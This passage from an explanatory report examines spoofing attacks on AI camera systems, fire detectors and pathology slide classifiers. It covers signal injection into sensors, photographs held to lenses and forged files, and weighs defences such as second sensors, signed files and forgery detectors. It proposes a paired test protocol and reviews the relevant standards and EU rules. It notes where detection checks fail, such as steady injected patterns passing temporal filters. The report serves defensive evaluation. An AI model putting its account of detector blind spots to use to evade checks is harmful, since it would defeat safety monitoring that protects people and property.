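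The check's errors are probably not spread evenly. The 2.7% of frames it missed may come largely from settings in which the interference reached the sensor weakly, and an attacker using such a setting could escape detection in every frame. A sensor with unusually high noise could also raise false flags for hours. Only long recordings from the installed camera can show how often that happens.

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, tested a monitor that looks for a covered lens or an abrupt change of scene. It compares each frame's brightness and fine detail with recent frames that it accepted as clean, and sends one notification per episode instead of one per frame. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of public video, but a test of that length can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of up to 0.33 an hour, or about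 eight a day.

### Forgery detectors

Forgery detectors are designed to spot edited photographs, and an injected pattern differs from an edit. Ren and colleagues tried two of these detectors on their injected images. Noiseprint looks for the faint traces that a camera model's processing leaves in every picture, and marks areas where those traces change. ManTraNet is a neural network trained to find areas that look inconsistent with the rest of the image.

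Noiseprint often failed. On two of the four published examples it marked areas that did not match the injected pattern, and on the other two it found nothing. One likely reason is that the pattern enters before the camera's processing, which then leaves the same traces on it as on the genuine part of the picture. ManTraNet detected the injection in most cases but also marked scattered spots elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to weaker side effects of the interference. Both detectors easily found an ordinary forgery made by copying and pasting part of a picture.

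The researchers don't report either program's detection rate or how many genuine images it falsely flagged, so nobody can repeat the calculation of flags per day for ManTraNet. Forgery detectors can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, ready-made forgery detectors performed close to chance on roadside video from which software had removed objects, misclassifying both genuine and altered frames.

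### Shielding

Shielding a camera makes injection harder but cannot detect it. Ren and colleagues added metal plates, fibres, sponge or tin foil to cameras that already had metal cases. Every material dimmed the injected pattern, but none removed it. Metal plates dimmed it most and sponge least. The pattern's colour hardly changed.

A camera cannot be fully shielded because light has to reach its sensor. A partial shield might still make a false flame too faint to trigger the detector, but coarse stripes could remain strong enough to hide a real flame. The researchers also propose an electronic filter just before the signal is converted to numbers, but they don't report testing one.

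### What human viewers noticed

Ren and colleagues also asked 40 people to pick out the falsified images. The participants were aged 21 to 45 and had varied technical backgrounds, but the paper does not describe them as pathologists. They saw two genuine and two falsified images in each of six categories, and knew that some were falsified but not how many. The researchers matched each false pattern to its background to give the attacker the best chance.

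| Images | Injected images missed | Genuine images called false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 85% | 10% | 53% |
| Fire | 51% | 38% | 56% |
| All six categories | 54% | 30% | 58% |

Viewers recognized 49% of the injected fires as fake, but they also called 38% of the genuine fire images fake, so the first figure alone overstates how well they could tell the two apart. For cells, they flagged 15% of the injected images and 10% of the genuine ones, so they could barely distinguish them and mostly assumed that an image was real. Each rate is based on only two images per category, and a different pair could have given quite different results.

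Viewers who spotted a false image mainly cited odd shadows, colours and contrast. A pathologist has other clues, such as whether the cells belong in that tissue, and might do better. But specialists can still be fooled. Radiologists who had been warned averaged only 75% at separating real X-rays from generated ones.

### Second sensors

The remaining checks use information beyond the single picture. The table gives the expected result for each kind of spoofing, with black pixels for comparison. Most entries are predictions based on how the checks work, because researchers have tested few combinations of check and spoofing.

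| Kind of spoofing | Black pixels | Second sensor | Agreement over time | Signed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen held up to the lens | No | Yes, if it measures heat or depth | Only when it appears | No |
| Image projected into the lens | No | Yes, if it measures heat | If it flickers or drifts | No |
| Interference with a CMOS camera's cable | Yes | Yes, if it measures heat | If it flickers | Only if the sensor protects its data |
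| Interference inside a CCD camera | Not tested | Yes, if it measures heat | Not if it is steady | No |
| File edited after capture | No | Yes, if its data travels separately | Not if the edit is consistent | Yes |
| Genuine scan filed under the wrong patient | No | A new scan would | No | Only if it covers the patient's identity |

A second sensor helps when it measures something the spoofing doesn't change. A fake flame injected into a camera's image gives off no heat, so a heat sensor in the same room should register nothing. An attacker can spoof thermal cameras too, but would have to fool both devices at once by different methods. A second camera of the same model beside the first is a weaker check, because the same interference could disturb both.

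The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the sensors themselves. Suppose a heat sensor detects 90% of fires and raises a false alarm in 2% of fire-free cases, independently of the camera. The camera's rates below come from the attacked YOLOv5 on the NASA pictures.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Fires missed under a hiding attack | False alarms under a creating attack |
|---|---|---|
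| Camera alone | 92% | 78% |
| Both must report a fire | 93% | 1.6% |
| Either one is enough | 9% | 78% |

Requiring both sensors to detect fire before sounding the alarm stops most attacks that fake a fire but does nothing against attacks that hide one. Accepting a detection from either sensor does the reverse. A system could instead sound the alarm when both detect fire and send a person to look when only one does.

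A depth sensor can help detect when someone holds a photograph of a fire up to the lens. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) used the distance sensors in two phones to detect photos taken of screens, printed cut-outs and projections. A neural network estimates from the picture how far away each part of the scene should be, and the software compares these estimates with the measured distances. It can therefore treat a street scene that measures as flat as suspicious without suspecting a photo of a plain wall.

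On an iPhone the method caught 94.81% of such pictures. On a Samsung phone it caught 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of genuine scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false flag rate as 0.02%, but this may be a mistake for 2%, since there were only 44 genuine scenes and a single false flag would be about 2%. In a similar task, 43 university students sorted 16 photographs, half of them taken from a television screen, and were right 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing.

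The method is not ready for use in fire cameras. The phones' sensors reached only about 8 metres, and analysing an iPhone photograph took 69 seconds on average. Reducing the detail of the iPhone's depth measurements cut the time to 3 seconds but raised false flags to 17.78%. Flames also have no solid surface to measure, so a real fire might produce confusing distance readings.

In pathology, the original glass slide is the best second source for checking an image. If the laboratory has kept the slide, someone can rescan it on another machine or look at it through a microscope.

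### Agreement over time

Requiring a detection to last for several frames can filter out brief faults without losing many real detections. When Dumitru and Spînu reduced false alarms this way, their system still found the fire or smoke in 23 of 24 test clips, down from all 24. None of the clips contained spoofing, so the improvement applies to false alarms with ordinary causes, such as clouds and steam.

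A steady false image, like those that Ren and colleagues produced, would pass such a filter. More elaborate checks test whether an object moves and changes size plausibly, but an attacker can account for those too. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow a target by camera, a check of this kind flagged only 2.8% of attacked cases, less than its 5% false alarm rate on normal input.

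Monitors for sudden changes have a similar gap. Ma and colleagues designed one for covered lenses and abrupt scene changes, so it might detect someone pushing a photograph in front of the camera. It deliberately excludes small local changes, which would include a small injected flame. On a large public video collection that included blurred and moved cameras, it caught only 2% to 3% of the tampered frames while flagging 4% to 5% of the normal ones. Thresholds set on one of the collection's two cameras did not work reliably on the other.

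### Signed files

A digital signature is a code that a device calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone can verify the code, and it no longer matches the file if a single pixel changes. If the scanners had signed their images and the viewing software had checked the signatures, the altered lung scans in the hospital test would have failed the check.

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. In *Signing Right Away*, Jang (2025) points out that ordinary signing software signs whatever pixels it receives, whether or not they came from the sensor. Someone with access to the inside of a device could feed in a fabricated video and get a valid signature for it. Jang proposes that the sensor and the processor identify themselves to each other, that the sensor attach a code to its data, and that frames be numbered to prevent old pictures from being replayed.

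*MIPI CSE*, a specification from the industry group MIPI Alliance, already covers this connection with error checks, a frame counter and protection against altered data. The MIPI Alliance designed its camera security framework for cars but considers it suitable for industrial cameras too. Such protection should reveal interference that corrupts data between the sensor and the processor, as in the CMOS tests. It would not reveal a flame injected into a CCD camera, because the false charge enters the signal before the camera converts it to numbers and the protection is applied.

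A signature also cannot show that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen produces a valid signature for a picture of the screen. For this reason, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a service for news organisations, adds depth measurements to the signed file.

Signing also depends on keeping the keys safe and on software that checks signatures properly. Jang cites a security firm that extracted secret keys from Canon and Nikon cameras. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a dog flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon withdrew the certificates used to verify its cameras' signatures, but the common verification tools did not check for withdrawn certificates by default, so they still accepted the picture. They rejected it only after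 Horshack turned that check on.

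## A test protocol that would reveal the damage

A fair comparison of miss rates and false alarm rates with and without an attack has to rule out other causes of a change. Ren and colleagues' fire test came close, but it left open whether the clean pictures also went through the camera. A tester could follow these steps:

1. List the spoofing types that the test covers and the ones it leaves out.
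2. Choose the unit to score: a frame, an alarm event, a patch or a slide.
3. Set the alarm threshold on clean data that will not appear in the test, then leave it alone.
4. Record every scene three times: clean, with the test equipment present but silent, and spoofed.
5. Label each recording by what was in front of the camera, and note separately what the picture appears to show.
6. Apply each kind of spoofing both to scenes that contain a fire or tumour and to scenes that don't.
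7. For each type and strength of spoofing, report the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the share of correct verdicts that flip.
8. Report the worst condition beside the average, and publish the counts.

### What to spoof and what to count

A result applies only to the spoofing types tested. A camera that copes with stripes may still raise the alarm at a photograph of a fire. Testers can reasonably leave out some types. For example, nobody has injected a recognisable flame into a CMOS camera, so a tester with such a camera could omit that type and say why.

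The tester can report attack strength as the change in the picture, such as the average change in brightness on the 0 to 255 scale, rather than as equipment settings. Readers can then compare different cameras, and the published results don't also serve as instructions for an attack.

| Unit | Use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Comparing detectors on still pictures | Neighbouring video frames are nearly copies of each other |
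| Alarm event | Testing a fire camera as people will use it | The tester has to define when an alarm begins and ends |
| Patch | Finding out whether a false pattern fools the model locally | It doesn't show whether the diagnosis changes |
| Slide | Testing the diagnosis | Each slide should come from a different patient, which makes large tests expensive |

The threshold must stay fixed because changing it can hide the damage. If spoofing lowers every score and the tester then picks the best threshold for the spoofed pictures, the new threshold will be lower and the detector will seem unharmed. An installed alarm has to use the threshold it already has. The software version, the camera settings and the rule for combining frames must also stay fixed.

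### Three recordings of each scene

The silent recording separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the set-up. A device, a monitor or an extra cable near the camera can change the picture even when switched off. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 100 fires in the clean recordings, 30 with the equipment silent and 40 under spoofing. The set-up then accounts for 18 of the 28 extra misses and the attack for 10.

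The meaning of "silent" depends on the type of spoofing. With a photograph, the person holding it stands beside the camera but keeps the photograph out of view. With a projector, the device is in place but its lens is covered. With an edited file, the software opens and saves the picture without changing it. The tester should randomize the order of the recordings, because daylight and the camera's temperature change during the day.

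A real fire never burns the same way twice, so it is hard to make three matching recordings of one. A video of a fire on a monitor repeats exactly, as long as all three recordings use the same monitor. Scoring the original video file too shows how much the monitor lowers the score. The tester can then check the result on a few real fires by alternating silent and spoofed periods while each one burns. ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2023), the final proof of a standard for video fire detectors, describes suitable test fires, such as smouldering wood, glowing cotton and burning polyurethane.

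Step 6 also guards against testing interference only on scenes with a fire or only on scenes without one. A detector that raised the alarm at any picture with stripes would get a perfect score if the test put stripes only on real fires. A detector that never raised the alarm under interference would do equally well if the test injected flames only into empty rooms.

### Why pairing matters

Recording the same scene under each condition lets the tester compare outputs scene by scene. In a hypothetical test, a detector analyzes 100 fires, each recorded once without spoofing and once with it.

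| | Found when spoofed | Missed when spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| Found when silent | 68 | 12 |
| Missed when silent | 2 | 18 |

The miss rate rises from 20% to 30%. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large.

1. The detector gave the same verdict in both conditions on 86 fires. These say nothing about the difference, so the test ignores them.
2. On the other 14 fires the verdict changed, 12 times for the worse and twice for the better.
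3. If spoofing had no effect, each of the 14 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss.
4. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 tosses is 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴, or about 1.3%.

If the tester had used 100 fires for the silent condition and 100 different ones for the spoofed condition, the same miss rates would have been much weaker evidence. A gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from −2 to 22 points, compared with 3 to 17 points for the paired test. Pairing removes the variation caused by some fires being harder to see than others.

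The test needs more than the two miss rates. If 25 verdicts had changed for the worse and 15 for the better, the rates would still be 20% and 30%, but the probability would be about 15%. The detector would be erratic, but there would be only weak evidence that spoofing made it worse. Papers therefore need to publish all four counts.

Ren and colleagues did not publish such counts, so readers can only work out that the attack hid between 87% and 100% of the fires that YOLOv5 had found in the NASA pictures.

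McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but patches from one slide are not, and neither are frames of one fire. In a very large test, the result can also be statistically significant when the effect is too small to matter, so the report should give the flip share alongside it.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can learn a lot by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does with slide models. The study is about patch selection, not spoofing. Software often passes only some of a slide's patches to the model, to save computing time or skip blank glass. The researchers kept the slide, its label, the patch embeddings and the trained model the same and changed only which patches the model received, so any change in the result came from the selection.

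Researchers gave the model 128 patches per slide, either scattered across the tissue or all from one neighbourhood. On 954 prostate slides, they measured how well the model's cancer grades agreed with the reference grades, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Scattered patches lowered the score by 1.57 points and neighbouring patches by 17.96. A tester who recorded only the number of patches could not have explained this gap.

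Camelyon16 provided an explanation, because its tumour outlines show which patches contain cancer. The test set has 27 slides with very small metastases.

| Patches the model received | Trials in which any tumour remained | Small metastases found at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 63.7% |
| 128 scattered | 52.6% | 29.9% |
| 128 neighbouring | 10.0% | 7.3% |

With all the patches, the model separated these slides from normal ones with an AUC of 98.5%, but at the fixed threshold it still missed more than a third of them. This is another reason to measure at the threshold in use.

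On lung cancer slides from other hospitals, the same change lowered AUC by only 0.56 points. A model's drop in performance on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its drop on another, so a tester has to run the protocol on the system people will use.

Several of the study's habits would suit a spoofing test:

- It reports the score itself as well as the drop. A detector that falls from 65% to 60% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is worse in both conditions.
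- It treats five training runs with ten random selections each as repeated measurements of the same slides, not as 50 independent experiments.
- The researchers had looked at some test results before they fixed a rule for choosing one training setting. They say so, and call that comparison diagnostic. A tester can avoid the problem by writing down the threshold and the conditions in advance.

Interference in a spoofed scan might also cause the tissue-finding software to discard the wrong patches. In one of the BagShift tests, keeping only the largest connected piece of tissue preserved some tumour in 74.1% of trials with small metastases, compared with 99.6% when the software kept the same number of patches at random. The tester should record which patches reached the model, because the software may have already discarded the ones containing a missed tumour.

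### What a hundred scenes can show

If a detector reports 8 of 100 fires, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If it makes no errors in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after n trials without an error is 3/n.

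| Scenes | 95% interval if the measured rate is 8% | Upper limit if there were no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% to 25% | 11% |
| 100 | 4% to 15% | 3% |
| 400 | 6% to 11% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 6% to 10% | 0.3% |

A hundred scenes are far too few to show that a camera is safe, because showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 scenes without an error.

### The worst condition beside the average

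ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard for testing whether fingerprint readers and face scanners can spot fakes, gives an example of a misleading average. A laboratory tries ten kinds of fake on two systems. The first system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the higher average, but anyone who learns about the tenth kind can get past it every time. If something prevents attackers from using the tenth kind, the first system is better.

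However, the worst result in a long list is partly due to chance. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 20% in each of ten conditions, and the tester uses 50 scenes per condition. The worst measured rate will be about 29% on average. The tester should repeat the worst condition on new scenes before publishing its miss rate as the worst case.

Even a success rate measured over repeated trials is a minimum. ISO/IEC notes that a different tester may achieve a higher or lower rate with the same kind of fake, and that practice can raise the rate. The standard therefore suggests assuming that attackers use the best fakes they can get.

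### Scoring a detector together with a genuineness check

A genuineness check lets the system flag a picture and send someone to look, as well as sound the alarm or stay silent. The table combines YOLOv5's rates on the NASA pictures with an assumed check that flags 90% of spoofed pictures and 3% of genuine ones, independently of the detector. Whenever the check flags a picture, the system sends a person instead of sounding the alarm.

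| 100 scenes of each kind | Alarm | Silence | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire, no spoofing | 61 | 36 | 3 |
| Real fire, hiding attack | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| No fire, no spoofing | 6 | 91 | 3 |
| No fire, creating attack | 8 | 2 | 90 |

The miss rate under the hiding attack depends on how the tester counts the flags. Leaving them out gives about 92%, the same as without the check, because the detector misses nearly all the fires that the check lets through. Counting them as correct gives 9%. Neither number includes the delay for the 90 flagged fires, which wait for a person to arrive. If that takes five minutes, 1 of the 100 fires is reported at once, 90 are reported five minutes late and 9 are not reported.

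Even when nobody attacks, the check also delays the alarm by five minutes for about two of the 63 real fires that would have set it off. The tester should report flags in a separate column, give the typical and longest times from the start of the fire to the alarm, and run the detector and the check on the same recordings, since their errors may coincide.

ISO/IEC has measures for much of this. Laboratories report how often the check accepts a fake, how often it rejects a genuine user, how often the system gives no response and how long it takes. One measure for the whole system adds the share of attacks that succeed to the share of legitimate users it rejects. A system that rejected everyone would stop every attack but still score badly, and so should a fire system that flagged every picture.

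### Simulated spoofing and tests through a real camera

A tester can add the false pattern to stored pictures in software or produce it in a real camera.

| | Software simulation | Real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, with thousands of pictures from one computer | High, with staff, a shielded room and separate recordings for every condition |
| Realism | Only as good as the assumptions about what spoofing does to a picture | Includes the lens, the automatic exposure and the colour processing |
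| What it misses | Weaknesses of the particular camera, drift over time, effects that nobody has modelled | Rare scenes, large fires, other camera models, settings that the tester didn't try |

Simulation can closely match a well-understood effect, as Zhang, Cheung and colleagues found when they compared simulated stripes with real ones. Their model would not help with an effect it didn't include, such as an injected flame.

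Simulation on stored photographs also can't test most genuineness checks, because the photographs contain no optically black pixels or heat sensor readings. ISO/IEC describes the same problem with biometric devices that have extra sensors, and adds that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

The two methods work best together. The tester can simulate every type and strength of spoofing on thousands of pictures, then test the worst conditions and a few random ones on a real camera in a shielded room. If the simulation changes 40% of verdicts and the real test changes 10% on the same scenes, the simulation overstates the damage. If the real test changes more, the simulation is missing something, and its reassuring results elsewhere deserve less trust.

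### One fire camera and one slide classifier

For a warehouse fire camera with a CMOS sensor, the natural unit to score is the alarm event. The tester could use 100 one-minute videos with a fire and 100 without, each filmed in a different place, and label each video by whether there was a fire. The tester would then spoof the camera with stripes at two strengths and with a photograph held up to the lens. The photograph would show flames when there is no fire and an empty room when there is one.

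Testing a slide classifier requires slides from many patients, here 60 with a tumour and 60 without. Pathologists would make the correct diagnosis from the glass slides so that a false scan could not mislead them. Nobody has yet put a convincing false tumour through a slide scanner, so the tester would add the false patches in software. For the silent version, the tester would run a scan through the same software without altering the image.

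All the numbers in this table are invented. Flipped verdicts are those that were correct when the spoofing equipment was inactive and wrong during spoofing.

| System | Condition | Fires or tumours missed | False alarms | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire camera | Clean | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 | – |
| Fire camera | Equipment silent | 13 of 100 | 3 of 100 | – |
| Fire camera | Weak stripes | 21 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 12 of 184 (7%) |
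| Fire camera | Strong stripes | 45 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 40 of 184 (22%) |
| Fire camera | Photograph at the lens | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 168 of 184 (91%) |
| Slide classifier | Clean | 6 of 60 | 4 of 60 | – |
| Slide classifier | Software without changes | 6 of 60 | 4 of 60 | – |
| Slide classifier | False tumour in 1 patch | 5 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 7 of 110 (6%) |
| Slide classifier | False tumour in 10 patches | 4 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 34 of 110 (31%) |
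| Slide classifier | Stripes across the scan | 23 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 18 of 110 (16%) |

For both systems, the clean and silent rows are nearly the same, so the set-up itself did little harm. The fire camera's average miss rate under spoofing is 54%, which describes none of the three conditions well. The photograph is the camera's worst case. If the owner can mount the camera out of reach, the worst case becomes strong stripes, with a miss rate of 45%.

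A single false patch raised the slide classifier's false tumour reports from 4 to 11. All seven changes went the same way, which has a probability of 1.6% if the patch made no difference. The patch also made the classifier report a tumour on a slide where it had previously missed a real one. That verdict matches the scene label but for the wrong reason, so the tester should also check which patch the classifier responded to.

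### What biometric testing standards cover

Biometrics has the most developed rules for testing spoofed input. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, laboratories report errors separately for each kind of fake and single out the most successful one. The standard also separates impostors, who want the system to recognise them as someone else, from concealers, who don't want it to recognise them. This resembles the division between creating and hiding attacks. But ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device during presentation, such as a photograph held up to a face scanner, and not a pattern added inside the electronics.

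The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) covers a later point in the system. It defines an injection attack as replacing the sample that the device captured with another before the software extracts its features, for example by feeding in a deepfake video through a virtual webcam. This meaning of "injection" is narrower than the one in the camera research, where interference adds a pattern while the camera is still producing the picture.

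Neither document seems to cover interference inside a sensor, because such interference doesn't involve presenting anything to the lens or replacing a finished sample. The documents also don't apply to fire detectors or pathology software, though a tester could borrow their methods.

CEN initially limited the provisional European specification to three years. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), has been valid since February 2026. A worldwide equivalent, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year for the ISO/IEC standard and describes a laboratory that already tests products against the European version.

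### What fire and interference standards cover

Video fire detectors have their own standard, ISO 7240-29, *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024). It applies to detectors that work with visible light in and around buildings. It replaced a 2017 technical specification, which ISO has withdrawn.

The proof of the standard lists many tests. Laboratories light real test fires, vary the lighting, and shine fluorescent, halogen and other lamps at the camera to check for false alarms. They block the lens and put it out of focus. They also expose the detector to heat, cold, damp, shock and electromagnetic interference. The detector must signal a fault if dirt or a cover on the lens stops it from detecting fires, or if someone disconnects a detachable camera.

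None of the listed tests uses a spoofed picture, although a general clause requires immunity to anything that can cause unwanted alarms, which could include a photograph of a fire. The lamp tests would catch a detector that mistakes a beacon for a flame, and the lens tests might catch a photograph pressed against the glass if the software treats it as a cover.

The interference test in that list follows IEC 62599-2, a standard for fire and security alarms. Related standards include IEC 61000-4-3 for radio-frequency fields and IEC 60601-1-2 for medical electrical equipment. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier research had disrupted devices that complied with such standards. A compliance test applies the same disturbance to every product, while an attacker can adjust the signal to one camera's weak point. These tests would be more useful if testers also ran the detector on the pictures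 the camera produces during the test, with and without a fire in view, and counted the verdicts that change.

### Medical device guidance and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that helps diagnose patients. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations for AI in medical devices. The agency's website still listed the document as a draft in mid-2026, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of guidance topics. The agency has finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes to AI software that a manufacturer plans in advance. Retraining a classifier on spoofed slides could be such a change, and the manufacturer would need to repeat the spoofing test afterwards, because the new weights could fail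 in new ways.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the most relevant one. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. They must make the system resilient to faults and to outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

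An injected flame fits the second of those duties better than the third. A provider could argue that the model made no mistake, but the attacker still changed the system's output. The article also mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, and a heat sensor beside the camera would be one.

Article 15 doesn't name a test, however. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't explicitly require the declared accuracy to include results under attack. A provider could declare YOLOv5's clean accuracy of 78.5% and leave out the 15% result under attack. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the duty of resilience.

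The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The later date would apply to a slide classifier that counts as high-risk because of medical device law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

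Not every fire camera will count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives one example of a high-risk system, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A warehouse owner who buys a camera with smoke detection as a convenience feature may therefore get a product that Article 15 doesn't cover, and would have to ask the manufacturer for the flip counts.
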